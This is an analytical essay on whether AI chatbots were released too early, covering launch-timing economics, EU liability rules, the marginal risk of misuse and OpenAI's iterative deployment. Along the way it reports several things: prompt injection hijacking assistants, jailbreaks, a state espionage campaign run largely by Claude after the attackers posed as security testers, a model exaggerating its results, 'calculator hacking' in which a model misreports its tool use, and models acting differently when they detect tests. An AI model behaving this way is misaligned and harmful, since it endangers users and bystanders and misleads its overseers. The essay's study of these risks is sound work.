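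Anderson used the same reasoning to explain why companies release unfinished software. A program often becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than later ones, and customers find it hard to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is a large advantage. He called the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets. Chatbots fit this description only in part, because they are expensive to develop but in 2023 a user could switch to a rival by opening another web page. Still, a company that believes in the advantage can act on it even if the belief is wrong, and Schillace's email shows that at least one Microsoft executive believed in it.

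Customers could correct the incentive by paying less for insecure products, if they could recognise them. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which half the used cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer $2,000, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls to $1,000. Buyers of chatbots have a similar problem. Dempsey (2023), in *Generative AI*, criticised OpenAI for a "fix-it-later" approach and warned that firms building its models into their own products might not fully understand the risks.

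Even well-informed customers would pay mainly to protect themselves. Anderson cited Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop those computers being used to attack Amazon. Similarly, a customer might pay for an assistant that resists planted instructions, because their own correspondence is at risk, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to write a fraudulent invoice to a stranger. The developer therefore probably bears a smaller share of the damage from jailbreaks and misuse than from prompt injection.

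### A model of the release date

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer c in lost revenue and market position. If the developer released the product today, its flaws would cause total damage L. Repair work before release reduces that damage exponentially at a rate k, so after t months L·e^(−kt) remains. The developer bears a share s of the damage through lost customers, compensation and fines, and other people bear the rest.

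If nobody else gains or loses from the delay, the total cost of releasing after t months is ct + L·e^(−kt). It is lowest when another month of delay costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens when c = kL·e^(−kt). The best date for society is therefore

t = ln(kL/c)/k

The developer counts only sL instead of L, so its best date is

t = ln(ksL/c)/k

The gap between the two is ln(1/s)/k. Suppose c is $10 million a month, L is $1 billion and k is 0.2, which means the remaining damage halves about every three and a half months. The developer's choice depends on its share as follows.

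| Developer's share of damage (s) | Months before release | Damage left at release ($m) | Total cost, with delay ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 100 | 215 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 500 | 535 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A developer that bears a tenth of the damage launches eleven and a half months too soon, which saves it about $70 million and costs everyone else about $405 million. Raising its share to half removes most of the loss, so the law need not make developers pay for all the damage.

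The gap depends on s and k but not on L. If a product is more dangerous, both dates move later by the same amount, as long as the developer would wait at all. A company can therefore take more care over its most powerful system and still release it too soon, so OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4 do not refute the economic criticism.

Prompt injection does not fit the assumption that waiting steadily reduces the damage. Suppose damage F remains however long the developer works. Because F is the same on every launch date, it does not affect when to launch, but it does affect whether to launch at all and which functions to include. The developer counts only its share, sF, when it makes those decisions. For this weakness, then, the economic criticism is mainly about what the developer connects to the model.

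### What users lose by waiting

The model's biggest omission is the value of the product to its users during the delay. Suppose users would gain b a month beyond anything they pay. A month's delay then costs society c + b, and the best date becomes ln(kL/(c + b))/k. This equals the developer's date when

c/(c + b) = s

The developer chooses the right date if its share of the gains from an earlier launch equals its share of the damage. In the example, the two shares are equal when users gain $90 million a month, and the developer launches too late if users gain more.

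ChatGPT's first version was free, so its users kept whatever benefit they got from it, and b may have been large. But part of c may not be a cost to society, because when a late developer loses customers to an equally good rival, the rival gains what the developer loses. If $8 million of the $10 million went to rivals in this way and b were zero, the best date would be 23 months away instead of 15. Counting users can't establish the size of these effects, so showing that companies did not bear all the damage is not enough to show that they launched too early for society's good.

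The total of gains and losses also doesn't show who gets them. A million people may each save an hour while a few strangers lose their savings to fraud. One of the critics' four claims was that early release exposes people who never accepted the risk, and that might be true even of a launch that passes the economic test.

### An economic result that favours early release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), the best-known economic study of the question, models a software firm that chooses when to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Developing a patch is a fixed cost, because the firm can copy a finished patch to any number of customers for almost nothing, whereas a maker of physical goods has to repair each item. The software firm therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it later, when it has more customers.

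Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This finding doesn't confirm the criticism, although the monopolist does release a buggier product than a comparable seller of physical goods would, and invests more in support after the sale.

The launches of 2022 and 2023 took place among rivals. An earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues (2003), also covered a market with two firms. In that market, the firm whose product offers customers more value always enters earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs at first. Its customers get the product sooner and receive better support. Competition thus brings the launch forward, as critics say. But the monopolist launches too late, so an earlier launch may be an improvement. The comparison with a monopolist cannot show whether the competitor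 launches too early.

Neither result resolves the problem of harm to people who are not customers. A seller pays for some of its bugs through a lower price, because customers who expect trouble will offer less. The target of a scam written with a jailbroken chatbot is not a customer and has no influence on the price. Critics therefore have a stronger economic case against early release when flaws allow misuse than when they mostly annoy paying users.

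### Whether patches work on language models

*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011) reports that patching can make people better off overall if patches are cheap for customers to apply or for the vendor to develop. A hosted chatbot, unlike the leaked LLaMA, meets the first condition because the developer updates it on its own computers and users don't have to install anything.

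A patch can be easy to distribute and still be incomplete. OpenAI could close the redis-py hole, but training a model against known jailbreaks leaves unknown ones. Anderson described a milder version of this problem in ordinary software, using an imagined product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. Anderson calculated that a defender who tests 10,000 times as much, for ten million hours, finds 100,000 bugs and so has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. His assumptions actually give about 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance, which strengthens his point.

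Anderson thought the problem might be avoidable if one repair removed a whole class of bugs, or if the part of the system on which security depends was small enough to check thoroughly. Developers have no such repair for prompt injection. The second option resembles the NCSC's advice to limit what a model can reach, which developers can follow before release as well as after. The assumption of cheap and complete patches therefore holds fairly well for a chatbot's accounts and servers, but poorly for its guardrails, where a later fix often reduces the risk without removing it. Public use may still help developers find weaknesses, but that is a separate argument.

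### Italy's order and fine

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, made the first serious attempt in Europe to hold OpenAI accountable for launching ChatGPT. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the case to press reports of the fault of 20 March 2023. Ten days after the fault, the authority imposed an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025). On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and offered EU citizens a form to opt out of having their data used in training. These privacy changes did not address jailbreaks or prompt injection.

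The order still posed an economic threat. A company that launches early to win users gains less from doing so if a regulator can shut it out of a country within days. In the model, this lowers c, the cost of waiting, which makes a later launch more attractive.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It alleged that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had identified no legal basis for training on personal data, had not informed people properly, had no system for checking users' ages and had not carried out a campaign the authority had ordered in 2023. Only the first allegation concerned security, and it was about the failure to report the breach rather than the flaw that caused it. A penalty like this may get companies to report breaches, but it gives them little reason to delay a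 launch, because it does not grow with the number of flaws they leave in the product. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI objected that the fine far exceeded its Italian revenue at the time.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum, and annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns only which regulator had the power to decide the case. Under the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main or only European establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still rule on infringements completed before that date, but the judge held that it should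 have handed the case over. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections, so the judgment does not settle whether the company was at fault. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), argue that the ruling leaves a gap in enforcement around a launch. As PPC Land summarises their analysis, the court held that Italy had lost its power but did not hold that Ireland had gained power over what OpenAI did before February 2024, so possibly no authority can now punish that conduct. A foreign company could launch first, open a European subsidiary when regulators take an interest, and have every unfinished case moved to one country.

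OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the fault, but setting up a subsidiary takes preparation, so the date is weak evidence that OpenAI did it to escape the consequences. The ruling also came from a single first-instance judge, and regulators can still issue emergency orders. But if the ruling stands, European companies and foreign companies with an established subsidiary will answer to a lead regulator from their first day, while a foreign newcomer without a subsidiary may face no fine for its riskiest months.

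In July 2026, the Garante also fined the American operator of the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. It found, among other things, that the company had been late in assessing the risks to personal data. This finding is closer to the critics' complaint, because an assessment made after launch cannot inform the decision to launch.

### Product liability and security rules

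The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is one of two newer EU laws that address defects more directly. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the original launches. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update, and an attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.

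This raises s, but only for some kinds of damage. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy on its own. In Willison's example of an assistant that forwards private emails to an attacker and then deletes them, the victim might claim for the deletion but not for the theft. A person tricked into sending money to a fraudster would usually have no claim under the directive. Makers can generally avoid liability by showing that the defect was undiscoverable with the knowledge available at the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which has been public since September 2022. Makers might do better to argue that an assistant is not defective merely because it shares a weakness no one can remove.

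Liability can also discourage useful products. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* concludes that making vendors pay for losses is often inefficient, because they raise prices to restrict use and limit their exposure. Critics may welcome some restriction if it keeps a developer from giving an AI system both access to a private mailbox and the power to send messages. The study recommends security standards where attackers rarely strike before a patch exists, and splitting patching costs between vendors and users where attackers often do. Neither recommendation fits hosted chatbots well, because their users have almost no patching costs to share and attackers can exploit prompt injection without waiting for anyone to discover a new flaw.

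The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, relies on standards. Under the adopted timetable, makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet the main security requirements from 11 December 2027. The law covers software and devices, along with the remote computing they need to work. It seems to cover a chatbot's phone app, but probably not a chatbot that people can reach only through a website. The requirements include assessing risks and releasing products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If regulators applied the second requirement literally to prompt injection, it could keep almost any assistant that reads strangers' text off the market. The effect will depend largely on how far regulators accept limits on what an assistant can do as sufficient protection.

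The Act allows most makers to assess their own products. Anderson's experience with earlier security certificates is a reason for caution. When vendors paid for the evaluation, they had an incentive to look for the most lenient evaluator, and no system proved satisfactory in the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on.

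## Would the misuse have happened anyway?

Defenders often answer the charge of neglect by saying that misuse was inevitable. Someone who says this may be making any of three claims:

1. People will misuse any useful tool.
2. The people who misused these chatbots would otherwise have used another system.
3. Withholding a system only delays its misuse.

The claims need different evidence, and they would excuse the companies to very different degrees.

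### What each claim would justify

People commit fraud by telephone, post and email, so some of ChatGPT's first million users were practically certain to try fraud with a chatbot. A case of misuse therefore doesn't by itself prove that the developer was neglectful. But a developer can influence how much misuse occurs, just as a landlord can reduce burglary by fitting locks.

The claim that offenders could have used other systems would excuse far more. If every offender could have turned to an equally good system, the release added no harm through misuse, and holding it back would have deprived honest users without reducing that harm. For this to be true, another system must have existed at the time, and offenders must have been able to get it and do as much damage with it. It isn't enough that they would have been criminals anyway, because a fraudster who writes ten clumsy emails a day by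 hand will probably rob fewer people than one who sends a thousand fluent ones.

Even if withholding an AI system only delays misuse, the delay prevents some of it. If a scam becomes possible in July instead of March, the people it would have caught from March to June keep their money, and banks have four more months to prepare. The argument that misuse would happen eventually therefore justifies a release only if the public would lose more by waiting than it would gain from that protection.

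### Measuring the difference a release makes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing such claims by assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. The paper is about open-weight models, but the same comparison works for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how common the harm already is and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds to the harm, asks how easily people could improve their defences, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged those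 six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

They also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for finding weaknesses in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because an adapted model let non-experts do what had previously taken skill with Photoshop. The claim that misuse would have happened anyway can therefore be roughly right about one kind of misuse and wrong about another.

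The following example uses invented numbers to compare releasing a chatbot with withholding it. Suppose that offenders would put the chatbot to 100 harmful uses a month, and that a comparable system will be available elsewhere after four months. Until then, if the chatbot is withheld, half of the offenders would use worse tools and the rest would do nothing. If the developer releases the chatbot, there are 1,200 harmful uses in the first year. If the developer withholds it, there are 50 a month for four months and 100 a month for the other eight, or 1,000 in total. Withholding the chatbot therefore prevents 200 of the 1,200 harmful uses.

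More generally, let a be the number of harmful uses a month and L the number of months until a comparable system is available. Let q be the share of uses that offenders would manage with worse tools in the meantime, and w the damage each of those does compared with a use of the new system. Withholding then prevents harm equivalent to

a × L × (1 − qw)

uses of the new system. The example assumed that w was 1. If the worse tools did only half the damage, withholding would prevent the equivalent of 300 uses. Anyone who says that the offenders would simply have used another system is saying that qw is 1 or that L is zero. Anyone who says that withholding only delays misuse is saying that L is finite, which leaves open whether it is two months or two years.

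Withholding a monitored chatbot could also increase the harm (w > 1) if it drove enough offenders to unmonitored models. A fraudster who runs a model on his own computer escapes the monitoring that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT.

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the benefits of a release with the added risk, and it covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

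### What offenders could turn to in 2023

LLaMA is the best early test of how long offenders would have had to wait. Its files leaked on 3 March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. The original LLaMA only continued text, so it was awkward to instruct. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions for less than $600. They soon took down the public demonstration but had already published the method and training examples, so anyone with the leaked files could repeat the work.

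For simple writing, then, L was probably three or four months. The two senators' test supports this, since LLaMA wrote the fraudulent note that ChatGPT refused to write. A fraudster who wanted that note in December 2022 would have had to write it himself or get past ChatGPT's guardrails, but by the following spring he could have used LLaMA instead.

The wait was much longer for difficult tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a set of unusual programming tasks and finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first to do so was Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, which few people could run at home.

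OpenAI's releases also helped create the cheap derivatives, which weakens the case of defenders who cite them to show that misuse would have happened without OpenAI. The Stanford researchers produced their 52,000 training examples with one of OpenAI's models. Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative from the same month, was trained on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online.

### How far open models are behind now

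Researchers now measure the delay directly, as the number of months before an open-weight model matches the best closed one. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*). In May 2026 it found that the delay had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

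These averages may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, a four-month gap could be nearly eight months. The paper also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

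In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyberattack ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a particular flaw, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far on these as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no defenders.

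Epoch AI found a similar lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026 with a newer model, GLM-5.3. But the lag may not stay this short. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested the next leading open model, Kimi K3, and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing. AISI had found much the same with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally declined a task but usually complied when asked a few more times.

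A lag of 4 to 7 months matters only for misuse that needs the best available model. Someone who wants a convincing fraudulent email can use an open model that is years old, so withholding a new chatbot would prevent almost no fraud of this kind. For more advanced attacks, the lag helps if defenders use it well. AISI calls it preparation time, when organisations with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix their own weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Even a model that is months behind can be dangerous to those who haven't prepared. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models add little to the risk of automated attacks was reasonable in early 2024, but it would need new evidence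 now.

These recent figures don't justify the launches of 2022 and 2023, because when ChatGPT appeared, offenders did not have a range of free alternatives that had been catching up for years. A company that releases a chatbot of ordinary ability in 2026 can argue much more convincingly than OpenAI could that offenders would otherwise use another system.

### What attackers did with the chatbots

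Most evidence about real offenders comes from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic about their own customers. Both companies have reasons to look vigilant. OpenAI also benefits if its models seem to add little to crime, while Anthropic may be content for its models to seem powerful. Each can report only on offenders it caught on its own service. The reports are still useful because they include some details that are unflattering to the companies.

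In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since its first report in February 2024. It said offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new ways to attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that offenders increasingly used several companies' models. One Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator.

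The closest thing to a direct test of the claim about other systems is a Chinese case. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned for help polishing status reports on the same campaign, which suggests that it had gone ahead. The wider operation involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and also used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. The refusal evidently didn't stop these people, but it is unknown whether it made their campaign less effective.

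A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 seems to have needed the chatbot even less. OpenAI rated it Category 5, which it had not done for any operation it had disrupted before. The operators ran a fake research institute in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce campaign material. Without ChatGPT, the reports would probably have taken them somewhat longer to write.

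Other misuse seems less inevitable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used Claude to make ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and then sold it. Without an AI system, he might well have committed some other crime, but he probably couldn't have written the ransomware. For someone like him, q is close to zero until another sufficiently good model is available.

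The best-documented case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In September, Anthropic had noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks, and it concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

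The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

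A well-funded state group would certainly have spied on somebody without Claude, but it would have needed a larger team of skilled people to attack 30 organisations at once, or it would have attacked fewer. The claim that the same harm would have happened without AI therefore looks weak here. The claim that the group could have used another company's AI looks much stronger, since by September 2025 Anthropic had several competitors and open models were only months behind. Anthropic's release may have made little difference, even if AI agents together made a large one. Using Claude also exposed the group to detection by Anthropic, which a downloaded model would not have done.

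Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that people can use in this way because sophisticated attacks will "inevitably occur" and defenders need the same abilities to detect and stop them. This is a good reason to give defenders access but a weaker reason to give everyone access, since these attackers got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders.

Within a year, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), state services, criminals and lone individuals were all using similar methods, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of the set-up. One affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic acknowledges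 that criminals of this kind were scanning the internet for weak systems long before chatbots, but says that AI has increased the scale and severity of what they do.

These were the most striking cases, and Anthropic says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample is also not random, because they chose accounts on which they had enough detail. The rating is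 based on how worrying an account looked and does not measure the damage its owner did.

Anthropic measures what it calls uplift, meaning how much more harm an offender caused with AI than he would have caused with no AI at all. This is a kind of marginal risk. To judge one company's release, the comparison should instead be with the harm he would have caused using whatever other AI was available to him, which would usually give a lower figure. Neither comparison is easy to make from a company's records, which show what an offender asked for but not what he would have done without access to the company's AI.

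Together, the reports suggest that most of the offenders would have been active anyway, especially governments and established criminal groups. They give much less support to the idea that the offenders would have done as much damage without the models, and the added damage seems to have grown as models moved from writing text to carrying out attacks.

### Whether the release created its own excuse

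The argument about other systems rests on the assumption that competing chatbots would have arrived regardless of ChatGPT's release. Critics object that the release helped bring them about. Google, for example, hurried Bard out only after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI can't fairly cite competing chatbots as an excuse if its own release caused the rush to launch them.

In the earlier example, suppose that a comparable system arrives after four months only because the first release set off a race, and would otherwise have taken ten. Withholding the first system then prevents 500 harmful uses instead of 200. Someone who later judges by the four-month gap will underestimate how much misuse withholding could have prevented.

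Anthropic's behaviour supports the objection. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, and explained that the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed. This was a version of the inevitability argument, and the gap had narrowed largely because OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

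Defenders reply that systems of this kind were already close. Claude's existence in 2022 also supports their case, because it shows that a second company could build one. Developers could already pay to use GPT-3, and anyone had been able to download BLOOM, a very large open-weight model, since July 2022, though it was much worse at following instructions. Anthropic held Claude back, but OpenAI still hurried, partly because of a rumour about that chatbot.

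The reply shows that the technology was close, but it doesn't show that companies were about to release it to the public. Google had held back its earlier chatbot, Meena, for more than two years, and Anthropic held back Claude for most of a year. Both waited until another company had released a chatbot. Some company would probably have released a capable chatbot to the public within a year or two, because so many could and it takes only one. But that is much longer than the three or four months that the LLaMA leak suggests, and OpenAI's release probably cut a good part of that delay.

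Another difficulty arises when several companies rely on the same excuse. Suppose three companies are about to release equivalent chatbots. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, since offenders could use either of the others. The three marginal risks then add up to almost zero, although the three releases together may cause a great deal of harm. Marginal risk is a sensible guide for a company that can't influence its rivals, but a poor one for companies that could agree to wait or for a government that could require them all to.

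### Attacks that need the product

Everything so far concerns misuse, in which the offender wants what the model can do and might get it elsewhere. Most jailbreaks are of this kind. But in prompt injection, the attacker wants what the victim's own assistant can access, so the attack is impossible if the victim has no assistant.

Ana's assistant gives a thief who wants her correspondence an additional way in and closes none of the old ones. A defender of early release could answer that the thief would otherwise have sent her an ordinary phishing email. Perhaps he would, but Ana can learn to recognise such emails, while she may never see the instruction that hijacks her assistant. In its 2026 report, Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, among the methods that opportunistic hackers use.

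A defender could also say that if Microsoft had not exposed its users to this risk, Google would soon have done so. That may be true, but it is a prediction about another company's decision, and the objection about the race still fully applies. A carmaker that sells a car with bad brakes is not excused because a competitor was about to sell one too.

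## Does public use teach developers what the laboratory cannot?

A release can add to misuse and still be worthwhile if the developer learns enough from it. OpenAI based its release policy, which it calls iterative deployment, on that idea. It releases successive systems to the public and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. If this works, some of the harm to early users and bystanders leads to greater safety later. A company that tried to perfect its systems in private might wait for years and still be surprised when it released them.

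### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) drew on almost two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and other models through an API, which let them build software using models that ran on OpenAI's computers. The company wrote that this had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system.

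OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) generalised from this experience. OpenAI had once expected AI to change the world in one sudden step, which would mean that developers could practise for it only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

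The argument has four premises: public use shows developers how people will really use a system, which laboratory tests can't; developers use what they learn to make repairs; those repairs help developers more than the same exposure helps attackers; and the failures along the way stay small enough to learn from.

Even if all four are true, they don't show that a company should release a system as soon as it works. If there is a limit to what developers can learn in the laboratory, a company has a reason to release its system once its developers reach that limit. OpenAI had evidently not reached that limit when it finished training GPT-4, since the six months it then spent making the model safer produced results.

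OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people discuss a technology better when they have tried it. This argument doesn't depend on developers learning anything from the release. Events in 2023 give it some support. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the Italian regulator issued its order, the letter calling for a pause appeared, and the British and American cyber agencies published their first joint security guidelines. But people can adapt only to problems they can see, and a user may never find out that an assistant has obeyed instructions hidden in white text on a white background. ChatGPT's release also led Google and others to launch their own chatbots sooner, so while it gave society an early warning, it probably also shortened the time before the next systems arrived.

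### How much a laboratory can foresee

OpenAI's own researchers have produced some of the best evidence that a laboratory can foresee more than the argument assumes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to measure the forecast's accuracy.

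The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before seeing the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, cover only some of the 20 kinds. For those kinds, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

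The method did less well against the simple guess that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess in 11 of the 20 categories and was no more accurate overall, partly because many rates had barely changed. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method beat the guess in 8 of 11 categories.

The simulation's worst forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1.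 They report that a simulation would have revealed it before release, but they checked this after they knew about it.

The simulation also reduces a problem with ordinary testing, where a model may behave differently because the conversation looks like a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

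These results cover ordinary conversations much better than attacks. The researchers excluded conversations with attached files, business customers' traffic and all API traffic, so their sample probably contained few planted instructions. Any jailbreaks in it were aimed at the old model. An attacker changes tactics after seeing how a new model responds, but a replayed conversation contains only what somebody typed to its predecessor.

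The method can also miss rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

AI agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems, and letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the responses of files, programs and websites. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming agent. Another model then judged which record was real in pairs of one real and one simulated record. When the simulator had the original code and records of past responses, the judge chose the simulated record 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

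All this requires conversations with earlier models, which a company gets by releasing those models. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. That data also came from early release, because WildChat's compilers collected it by offering free access to ChatGPT's models.

Past public use therefore did teach OpenAI something it could not have invented in a laboratory. But the same data now lets the company predict much of a new model's ordinary behaviour without exposing anyone to it, so the argument that developers can learn only from release is weaker for new models than it was for the first. In 2022 OpenAI had two years of API traffic, but no model as capable as the one that graded these replies.

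### What early users taught OpenAI

In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content and for malicious software written with an early programming model. But its customers also used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to play out racist fantasies. The company said that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

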